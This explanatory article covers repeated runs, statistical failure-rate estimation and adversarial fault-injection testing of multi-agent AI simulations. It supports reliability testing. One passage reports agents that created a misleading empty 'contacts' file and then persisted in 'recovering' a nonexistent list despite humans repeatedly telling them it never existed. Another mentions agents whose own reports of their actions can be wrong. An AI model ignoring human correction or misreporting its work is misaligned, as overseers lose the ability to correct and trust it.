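# Repeated runs and adversarial testing for rare failures in multi-agent simulations

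## Multi-agent simulations and why their runs differ

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model of a setting, such as an office or a market, in which two or more AI agents act, exchange messages and respond to what happens. Organisations use these simulations to look for failures before they give the agents real customers or money. Two runs that start from exactly the same point can end differently, so a tester who has watched a few smooth runs still knows little about how often the system fails. This problem is worst for failures that are rare and severe. Testers can run the simulation many times and count the failures to estimate how often they occur. They can also disturb the simulation on purpose, for example by dropping a message or breaking a tool. This can expose failures that would take thousands of ordinary runs to appear, but it usually does not show how often they would occur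 in normal use.

### What a simulation contains

Each agent consists of a large language model (a program that generates text) and software that turns the text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, divides a simulation of such agents into four parts: an environment that responds to what the agents do; the agents, each with its model, prompts, tools and memory; infrastructure that carries their messages and holds shared data; and controls, such as access limits and monitoring, that restrict what they can do. Only the environment is virtual, and the agents should be the ones the organisation means to deploy. Testing each agent on single prompts cannot replace a simulation, because an agent's decisions depend on its accumulated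 history and may be quite different after several rounds of interaction with the others.

Suppose three agents have to buy forty office chairs by Friday. A scout looks up suppliers with a catalogue tool, an analyst compares the offers and recommends one, and a buyer holds the payment tool and places the order. The environment consists of the catalogue, simulated suppliers with stock and delivery times, and a clock. The agents write to a shared channel and keep notes in a shared file, which is their memory. The testers decide beforehand that a run fails if the buyer pays in advance for chairs that do not arrive by Friday.

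### How one word changes a decision

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four candidate tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A score $z_i$ becomes a probability by the formula

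$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At $T=1$ the four probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so in more than a third of runs this agent would begin with something other than its likeliest action. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the top action to 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers the top action to 45%.

In the purchasing team, a draw of this kind could work its way through as follows.

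1. The catalogue gives Friday as the estimated delivery date for a supplier called North. In one run the scout writes "North confirms delivery by Friday". In another, the draw falls on a different word and the message reads "North expects delivery by Friday".
2. The software copies the message into the analyst's context, the text from which the analyst's model computes its probabilities. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out, one differing token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.
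3. With "confirms" in the context, the likeliest reply recommends North, the cheapest supplier. With "expects", a request for a second quote becomes more likely, and in the second run the analyst makes one.
4. In the first run the buyer receives a recommendation with no open question attached, and pays. In the second it waits for the other quote and orders chairs that are already in stock, at a slightly higher price.
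5. North delivers on Monday. The first run has failed and the second has not, though the two were identical up to one word in the first message.

Real groups of agents go wrong in much the same way. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted, and they put all their effort into recovering it, even though humans repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

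Most differences in wording presumably don't affect the outcome of a run, but some can. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had a committee of five agents discuss a health-financing policy for 20 rounds. The software always took the highest-scoring token, so an undisturbed replay matched the original exactly. They then altered the model's internal state at a chosen point until it produced a different token, and let the discussion continue. In all 15 such continuations, the text kept differing from the original. In four, the change reached the agents' stated preferences or a decision, and three ended in a different final decision. Because the researchers selected these cases, the results show that a single token can change the final decision, but not how often that happens.

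### Where the randomness comes from

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation in agents' behaviour by the layer at which it enters. For a simulation, four sources matter most.

- The sampling of words. Every call to a model is a fresh draw, and it is easy to mistake the result for character. In simulated traffic with language models as drivers, *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) compared the variation between calls with the variation between drivers, and the first was between 1.0 and 4.8 times as large as the second. The differences between drivers within a run belonged to that run. They were not stable driving styles.
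- Tools and the environment. A catalogue lookup can time out or return a new price, and if another language model plays the suppliers, their replies are random draws too. Such differences can send runs apart even when the agents' own models always take the top token, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes.
- The order and timing of turns. If the three purchasing agents work at the same time, the analyst may write its recommendation just before or just after the scout's correction arrives. Retries and timeouts have a similar effect, since a reply that comes a second late can put the software on a different path.
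- The serving hardware. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$, which yields 0, whereas doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The load on the server can therefore shift the scores slightly and swap two tokens that nearly tie, even at temperature zero.

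A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, controls only the draws from that generator. Runs with the same seed can still differ because a web page has changed or because other customers are using the same server. Testers who want an exact replay also have to freeze the tool results, the memory and the hardware settings. An exact replay is useful for diagnosing a failure that has already happened, but it can't help estimate how often failures happen, because every replay produces the same result.

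A system whose runs repeat exactly can still be sensitive to small changes in its input. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) describes an earlier committee experiment that removed all randomness and varied only the wording or formatting of the case, using 20 versions with the same facts and options. Across 12 policy scenarios, these variations often changed the committee's final recommendation.

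They also ran committees on commercial model services, with identical prompts each time, and measured how quickly the runs drifted apart. In one scenario, the gap between committees' average preferences grew at a fitted rate of 0.022 per round when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles, and 0.095 with a mix of models. At these rates, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.5 and about 5, respectively, over rounds 3 to 20. Letting agents reread only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the drift in all four scenarios where they tried it, as one would expect if differences grow by passing through the shared text.

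### Failure rates and configurations

A run is one complete execution of a simulation. The configuration is everything the testers hold fixed between runs: models, prompts, tools, memory, environment and settings. A failure is an outcome the testers defined as unacceptable before making the runs, and the failure rate is the probability that a run of a given configuration ends in failure. An intervention is a deliberate change to the simulation, such as a lost message, a broken tool or a malfunctioning agent. A nominal run takes place under ordinary expected conditions, without interventions.

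For many failures, testers have to check the state of the environment, since an agent's own account of it may be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the purchasing team, the outcome is whether the chairs arrived.

The configuration includes the wording of prompts, the agents' tools and even the computing resources. Reid and colleagues argue that rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect makes a different agent, and the committee experiments support this. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources. A failure rate measured on one configuration is evidence about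 another only to the extent that there is reason to think the differences don't affect the rate.

Comparing two configurations with one run each is even riskier. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that act after the ranking and so cannot affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first should have stayed the same, but it moved by as much as 2.4 percentage points because each rerun sampled new outputs from the diagnosing agent. Someone unaware of this would have concluded that one of the later agents was making the diagnoses worse.

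### Runs as random draws

Each run can be treated as the toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability $p$ of failure that depends on the configuration. If testers see $k$ failures in $n$ runs, their best simple estimate of $p$ is $k/n$. If 2 of 20 purchasing runs fail, the estimate is 10%, but a true rate of 5% or 20% could easily have produced the same count.

A confidence interval gives a range of estimates for the true failure rate. For 2 failures in 20 runs, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. For 20 failures in 200 runs, the estimated rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to between about 7% and 15%. Ten times as many runs made the interval about a third as wide, because the width usually falls with the square root of the number of runs. If testers repeated the whole set of runs many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about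 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Roughly speaking, rates outside the interval fit poorly with what the testers saw.

Published work often rests on very few runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used six conversations of 200 rounds for each model, and its estimates of how much conversations differ became steadily more precise as the number of runs analyzed rose from three to six. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) asked a company's document-search system 739 questions, ten times each, and lists limited precision on rare events among the study's weaknesses. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance that ten runs all succeed is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, so ten clean runs barely help to distinguish it from an agent that never fails.

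All of this assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Three things commonly violate this assumption.

Shared memory is the most direct way for runs to become linked. If the notes file survives from one purchasing run to the next, a false note about North's delivery times can spoil every later run. Shared services link runs less visibly. When fifty runs start at once and time out because the catalogue server is slow, the fifty timeouts reflect one event. If the company that supplies the model updates it partway through, the runs before and after the update belong to different configurations, and a rate pooled across them may not describe either one.

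Dependent runs usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. When runs come in batches of $m$, and outcomes within a batch have correlation $\rho$, $n$ runs provide about as much evidence as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, a hundred runs in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 18 independent runs. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested disturbances at points where the top two tokens nearly tied, and the text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials, with a 95% interval from 10.9% to 12.7%. But the trials repeatedly disturbed the same ten token positions in five model calls, and they caution that the interval does not cover the uncertainty over new prompts or models. Agents that read each other's messages within a run are also dependent, so a run with three such agents still supplies only one independent draw.

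### The Gradient Institute's three claims

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues drew three conclusions for organisations that test multi-agent systems. Estimating how likely a configuration is to fail requires repeating the simulation from its starting conditions. A lack of observed failures should not count as evidence that there are none. And for tail risks, outcomes that are improbable in any one run but severe, adversarial testing and interventions suit the purpose better than many repetitions under nominal conditions. (Adversarial testing means choosing or searching for conditions likely to cause failure, where ordinary testing would sample typical ones.)

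The first claim follows from treating runs as draws. The second is right as a warning but too strong if taken literally. Ten clean runs are good evidence against a failure rate of 50%, which would produce them about once in a thousand attempts, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1%.

The third claim depends on more assumptions than the others. Suppose the purchasing team pays for late chairs mainly when a supplier's warning message gets lost, which happens in one run in 5,000, and that half of those runs then fail. The overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, so a thousand nominal runs would all come out clean about nine times in ten. If the testers delete the warning themselves, ten runs will almost certainly expose the failure. Those runs let them estimate the conditional failure rate, the probability of failure given that the message is lost, but they need another way to estimate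 how often the message is lost. The method also saves runs only if someone thinks to delete that message, and failures caused by disturbances nobody thinks of remain as hard to find as before.

The interventions that Reid and colleagues list give a fair idea of where to start:

- breaking communication channels or software tools, or making them work only intermittently
- changing the environment unexpectedly, cutting resources or imposing deadlines
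- adding a malfunctioning or hostile agent to the group
- giving agents ambiguous instructions or contradictory goals, or withholding information from some of them

They also recommend two milder experiments. One rewords prompts without changing their intent, and the other increases the number of agents to see whether the group's behaviour changes abruptly at some size. Even with all these tests, a simulation still differs from the real setting, so they suggest multiplying simulated failure rates by a safety factor.

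Their follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 August 2026, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. It mostly concerns agents that belong to different organisations, but it also restates the earlier claim that runs from exactly the same state can end differently, so testers need repetitions. It adds reasons why this is hard to act on. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, so testing can require a prohibitive amount of computing. Agents also adapt to one another and to their shared environment, so the failure rate may change while testers are measuring it. Existing methods deal with these problems by simplifying the simulation, which leaves a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what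 happens in deployment. The follow-up describes the lack of better standards as an open problem.

It is more specific about interventions than its predecessor. It recommends fault injection, which means introducing a specified technical fault at a specified point. The points it lists are handoffs between agents, document retrieval, memory, tools and outside services. The faults include delayed responses, malformed messages, corrupted intermediate results and tools that contradict each other. For each fault, testers should measure whether the whole system contains it, amplifies it or recovers from it.

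## Ten runs each of the same coding agents

Researchers have measured run-to-run variation most thoroughly in single agents that repair software. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, uses SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent receives a report of a bug or missing feature and edits the code, and unit tests determine whether the run succeeded.

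The researchers tested three language models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the software that turns a model's text into actions. The researchers wrote a minimal scaffold themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview had trained in it. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at temperature zero and at a recommended temperature. Ten runs of each of these 12 set-ups on all 500 tasks come to 60,000 runs.

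Most published scores come from one run per task. Here each set-up has ten such scores, which differ only by chance. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who changes a prompt, reruns the benchmark once and sees a two-point gain therefore has little evidence that the change helped, since reliably detecting a gain of that size takes about nine runs per agent. Practice has improved somewhat, with Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifying three attempts per task.

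### Where the runs separate

Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero attempted the same task, which was to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Their outputs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that the wording decided the outcome, because later tokens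 could also have differed for unrelated reasons.

Many differences between runs are harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks and found that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the details of the calls. Differences in the choice and order of tools predicted whether a run succeeded, but differences in the details did not.

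### Why temperature zero still gives different runs

At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the coding scores was 1.0 to 1.8 points, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token and an agent should therefore repeat itself exactly. The standard deviation was no lower than at the recommended temperature in any of the six pairings, but ten scores per set-up are too few to tell whether it was really higher. It makes sense that the spread hardly changed, because two runs that diverge at token 56 still have nearly all their decisions ahead of them.

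Thinking Machines asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The previous section traced such differences to rounding and to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. Batch size matters because the software splits its sums among the graphics chip's cores differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. When Thinking Machines used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. For ordinary text generation, it rejects the common explanation that the order changes because cores finish at unpredictable moments, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times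 on the same data gave results identical to the last bit.

The fix makes inference slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The fix also doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to solve.

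How much the hardware affects a model's answers depends partly on how precisely it stores numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The competition has only 30 problems, which inflates the 16-bit figure, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. In one case where two answers diverged, "know" was almost six percentage points more likely than "have" to be the next word in the first answer, while "have" was a hundredth of a point more likely in the second.

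Even with exact arithmetic, runs could still differ because of the environment. When Anthropic enforced strict memory limits on a set of programming tasks, 5.8% of runs hit infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. Under the strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use was sometimes enough to shut down the agent's workspace. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because model services respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they haven't measured this.

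Temperature zero can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the minimal scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. Testers who choose temperature zero for repeatability may be measuring the failure rate of an agent that nobody intends to deploy.

### At least one success, or five out of five

Suppose an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p_i^k$. Averaged over all $N$ tasks, these are pass@k and pass^k. Since nobody knows $p_i$, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from the number of successes $c_i$ in $m$ runs, by working out what would happen if one picked $k$ of the $m$ runs at random:

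$$a_i=1-\binom{f_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad b_i=\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

Here $f_i=m-c_i$ is the number of failures on task $i$, $a_i$ is the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, and $b_i$ is the estimated chance that all $k$ succeed. The average of $a_i$ over all tasks estimates pass@k, and the average of $b_i$ estimates pass^k.

For a task with seven successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the task counts as 21/252, or about 8%, in the average for pass^5. It counts as 100% in the average for pass@5, because with only three failures, any five runs must include a success.

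Pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick out a good result and discard the rest, as a programmer with reliable tests can. Pass^k matters when every run has consequences. For example, the purchasing team in the previous section pays real suppliers, and a later good order doesn't undo a bad one.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. Two imaginary agents with the same single-run score provide a useful comparison.

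| | At least one success in five | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds in 34.4% of runs | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, as measured | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| 34.4% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The top row follows from $1-0.656^5$ and $0.344^5$. The measured agent succeeded in all five attempts about thirty times as often as that row predicts, so its successes must be concentrated in particular tasks. Chance still matters a lot, since about 37% of tasks would have both successes and failures in five attempts. In simulation testing, an average failure rate over many scenarios can hide a few that fail nearly every time.

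More capable models still give inconsistent results across runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on two benchmarks. They scored consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an agent performs well. Consistency was modest throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

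### Separating tasks from runs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses how far results depend on the task as opposed to the run:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success rates between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. An agent that scores 50% has an ICC of 1 if it always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, and an ICC of 0 if it has an even chance on every task.

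Bjarnason and colleagues don't report an ICC, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The DeepSWE-preview scores in the table's set-up had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each score averages 500 outcomes, so $\sigma_w^2$ is about $500\times0.015^2=0.11$. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a mean of 34.4% is $0.344\times0.656=0.23$. About half of the variance is therefore between runs, so the ICC is about 0.5.

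Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, made 64 runs per question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. On its hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, but their figures make the greater consistency doubtful. The figures imply a within-question variance $\sigma_w^2$ of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's result on a given question was harder to predict. GPT-5's ICC was higher only because its between-question variance $\sigma_b^2$ was higher by an even larger factor, at 0.16 compared with 0.02. GPT-4o failed almost every question, which left little room for either kind of variance.

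The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, which matters more for rare failures. If every scenario fails in 1% of runs, the ICC is zero even though nearly all runs end alike. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) drops the ICC for this reason and uses the average standard deviation of repeated scores on the same case. Reporting $\sigma_w^2$ alongside the ICC seems best, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend.

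Testers can also use the two variances to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is $\sigma_b^2/n+\sigma_w^2/(nT)$. If $nT$ is fixed, only the first term can shrink, so more tasks with fewer runs each give a more precise average. But for estimating the failure rate of one particular scenario, only more runs of that scenario help.

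### When the judge varies too

Unit tests show whether code works, but many simulations need a judge to read the transcript and decide, for example, whether an agent misled a customer. The judge is often another language model, which can give different verdicts on the same transcript. Mustahsan and colleagues used such a judge without checking its consistency, so part of their $\sigma_w^2$ may come from variation in the judge's verdicts.

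To separate the judge's noise from the agents', testers can freeze the transcripts and rerun only the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 258 tasks in which agents work with images and simulated apps. Judging the same transcripts three times gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Three complete reruns of the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. If the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation from GPT-5.4 itself is $\sqrt{1.21^2-0.95^2}$, or about 0.75 points. For Kimi, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible; three repetitions are too few to separate the two sources. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, attributes 40% to 80% of the variance in judged scores to differences between runs and 5.5% to 37.5% to the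 judge.

Rerunning a judge can't expose an error that it makes every time. Kimi's success rate was 41.5% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and 50.4% with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a gap about ten times the noise from rerunning either the agent or the judge. On 100 transcripts that three people also labelled, the Claude judge passed 34 and the human majority passed 44. Such a bias matters more when it differs between agents, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a fixed judge's error rate can depend on which agent it is judging. In one comparison, the judge confidently preferred the worse agent. Having people label a sample from each configuration would help detect this, especially where failures are so rare that false alarms could outnumber them.

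### From one agent to several

The reasons for variation at temperature zero apply at least as strongly to groups, because a group makes more model calls and two nearly tied tokens can swap ranks in any of them. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* found differences between group conversations at temperature zero, but the agents also had new names in each conversation, so those runs can't show how much of the difference came from the hardware.

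Averages can also hide individual reversals in groups of agents. In *CausalOdyssey*, a chain of agents ranks diagnoses. One rerun changed whether the correct diagnosis came first for 57 of 624 patients, but gains and losses mostly cancelled, so the total share with the correct diagnosis first changed far less.

Pass-or-fail results don't show what the agent did, which matters more when agents work in a group. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on each case and found 38 sets of runs in which the medical orders differed but the verdict did not. In 36 of these sets, all five runs failed. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would see no variation, but a second agent acting on the orders would receive different instructions from run to run.

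The numbers from these runs don't carry over to groups of agents. If three agents each did their part correctly in 90% of runs, their errors were independent, and any error made the whole task fail, the group would succeed in about 73% of runs. But agents may catch one another's mistakes or copy them, so the true figure could be well above or below that. Nobody seems to have done repeated runs of interacting agents on a scale close to the 60,000 coding runs, or worked out how much of a group's variation comes from its members, their order of speaking, the environment and the judge. Bjarnason and colleagues also left out scaffolds that summarise or shorten an agent's history, which long-running agents often need.

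The agents also failed often, in 36% to 84% of runs on average. Ten runs per task are enough to describe such agents quite well, but they would reveal almost nothing about a task that an agent fails once in a thousand runs.

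## One society of fifty agents, run ten times

The 60,000 coding runs tested agents that worked alone. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran a whole society of agents in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Fifty agents exchanged messages in a closed world for about 70 hours. Each agent had a persona (a fixed description of a fictional person) and a memory that it wrote itself. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. They had no task. An agent took a turn when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and on each turn it could contact anyone or no one.

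The researchers ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions. They used the same versions of the model and its serving software throughout but did not fix the random seeds, so the runs differed only because of word sampling and its effects on the timing of turns.

At eleven checkpoints in each run, the software saved every agent's persona, memory and conversation history. The researchers then gave personality questionnaires and other tests to copies of the agents outside the running world. Questions put to the agents themselves would have entered their memories and could have changed the rest of the run. (Researchers can also restart a world from such a copy, with or without a disturbance.)

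### What stayed the same

In every world, communication was broad in the first hours and then narrowed to a small number of lasting pairs. A pair counted as lasting if the two agents were in contact in at least seven consecutive hours. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs met this definition.

Alisch and colleagues computed 37 measures for each world, such as the density of the network and the rate at which pairs fell silent. They called a measure stable if its standard deviation across the ten worlds was less than 0.71 times its mean, and 32 measures passed. The threshold comes from a significance test that requires the mean to lie at least 4.44 standard errors from zero. With ten worlds, this means a standard deviation below $\sqrt{10}/4.44 = 0.71$ times the mean.

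This is a lenient standard of repeatability, since a measure with a mean of 10 could come out at 3 in one world and 17 in the next and still meet it. Most measures varied much less. Among the 31 that the researchers plotted, the median standard deviation was 17% of the mean. With that much variation, ten worlds are enough to estimate the mean to within about 12%.

The five measures that failed describe whether agents preferred contacts who resembled them or came from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, and such a measure can fail this test even if it varies very little. For example, a value that stayed between −0.02 and 0.02 in all ten worlds would probably count as unstable despite being highly repeatable. The failures are better read as a lack of evidence for these preferences than as a sign that the worlds differed.

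### Whether the same pairs formed again

The number of lasting pairs could be stable even if different agents paired up each time, so the researchers counted the pairs that became lasting in at least four of the ten worlds. They found 23.

They compared the 23 pairs that lasted in four or more worlds with two estimates of what chance would produce. The first assumes that every pair has the same 6.6% probability of lasting in each world, independently of the others. The expected number of recurring pairs is then $1225 \times P(X \ge 4)$, where $X$ is binomial with ten trials and probability 0.066. This comes to 3.5, far below 23, but it ignores that some agents are more sociable than others, and two sociable agents will often end up together even if nothing is special about the pair. To account for this, the researchers took each world's network of lasting pairs and repeatedly swapped partners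 at random, keeping each agent's number of partners the same. Over 400 repetitions, this gave an average of 12.2 recurring pairs, with 97.5% of the results at 18 or below.

So the observed number was 1.9 times what sociability alone would produce. The effect is real in this configuration but small, about eleven extra pairs out of 1,225. There were 56 pairs that recurred in at least three worlds, against an expected 53, which is no detectable excess. The excess also disappears if a pair counts as lasting after four hours of contact, though it holds for every threshold from five to ten hours.

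The recurrence of particular pairs did not appear in any other configuration tested. In ten worlds run with Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more worlds, although sociability alone predicted 1.9 such pairs. An excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. The researchers also ran five worlds with each of three other collections of personas, using the original model, and again found no excess. These five-world tests were weak, since random sets of five worlds from the original ten usually failed to show the effect either. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had lasting contact with 39 of their 49 possible partners, so particular pairs could hardly stand out.

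A second finding transferred only in part. In the original configuration, pairs whose first messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were about 1.3 times as likely as others to become lasting pairs. This pattern held for two other collections of personas but not for a third. The ratio was 1.39 in the first Llama 4 Scout world, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported a successful replication. The average over all ten worlds was 1.04, and the other nine averaged about 1.00.

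### Why fifty agents are not fifty observations

For most purposes, ten runs of a fifty-agent society supply ten observations, even though they contain 500 agent histories. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested how interaction affects eight copies of one model that differed only in their private briefings. In some runs the copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, and in others they received the briefings but never talked. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after.

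Answers shifted more in the runs with discussion, by about 0.18 points per personality trait. Agents that wrote a similar amount of text alone shifted about three quarters as much, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant, so much of the shift may come from accumulating text rather than from interacting with other agents. The experiment also measured how far agents' answers shifted, not how strongly the shifts within a run were correlated. But agents in a run share a history, which is reason enough to treat the run as the unit of analysis, as Zheng and colleagues do.

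Whether a result looks conclusive can depend on whether the analysis counts runs or agents. One side experiment compared three runs with three others. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest p-value a two-sided permutation test can give is 2/20, or 0.10. No difference, however large, could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting the 24 agents on each side instead could have made the same data look like overwhelming evidence.

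### An instruction that is easy to miss

Alisch and colleagues changed models and personas deliberately, but researchers can also change a configuration without noticing when they rebuild a published simulation from its description. In *ODD+LLM* (2026), Downes, Milletich and Hirst rebuilt a naming game that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in 2025. In the game, 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each picks one of two letters, M or Q. A match earns both agents 100 points and a mismatch loses them 50. Each agent sees its last five meetings, and after a while the whole population uses the same letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations settle on one letter much more often than the other, even if individual agents have no preference.

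Downes and colleagues used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran a baseline and seven variants 20 times each. Each variant changed one detail that someone rebuilding the simulation might get wrong, such as the layout of the agent's memory or the order of its entries. The baseline settled on M in 7 of 20 runs, a share of 0.35 with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.57. Six of the variants had shares between 0.30 and 0.55.

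The remaining variant settled on M in all 20 runs, and took about 5 rounds instead of 16. In the original prompt, the model predicts, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" will choose. In this variant, the model was told that it was itself a player, which is how most people would probably write the prompt if they had overlooked that detail. Even if the baseline share were 0.57, the top of its interval, 20 out of 20 would happen by chance only about once in 76,000 sets of 20 runs.

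Tests of single decisions did not predict this. Before running the populations, the researchers asked the model for its choice 300 times in each of several situations. With no history, it chose M 68% of the time in the baseline and 59% when addressed as a player, the lowest figure of any variant, even though M always won in the populations given that wording.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents to see whether someone could rebuild each one without guessing. No paper fully specified its main call to the model, and 77% of the details about how software builds the prompt and interprets the reply were at least partly unspecified. About 37% of the papers did not give the number of runs. One person rated all the papers using new criteria, so the percentages are rough. On average, a paper left 25 choices open. Even with only two options for each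 choice, such a description would fit more than 33 million configurations.

### How many runs are enough

Twenty runs were plenty to distinguish 0.35 from 1.00, but too few to tell whether the baseline population favours either letter, since 0.50 lies well inside the baseline's interval.

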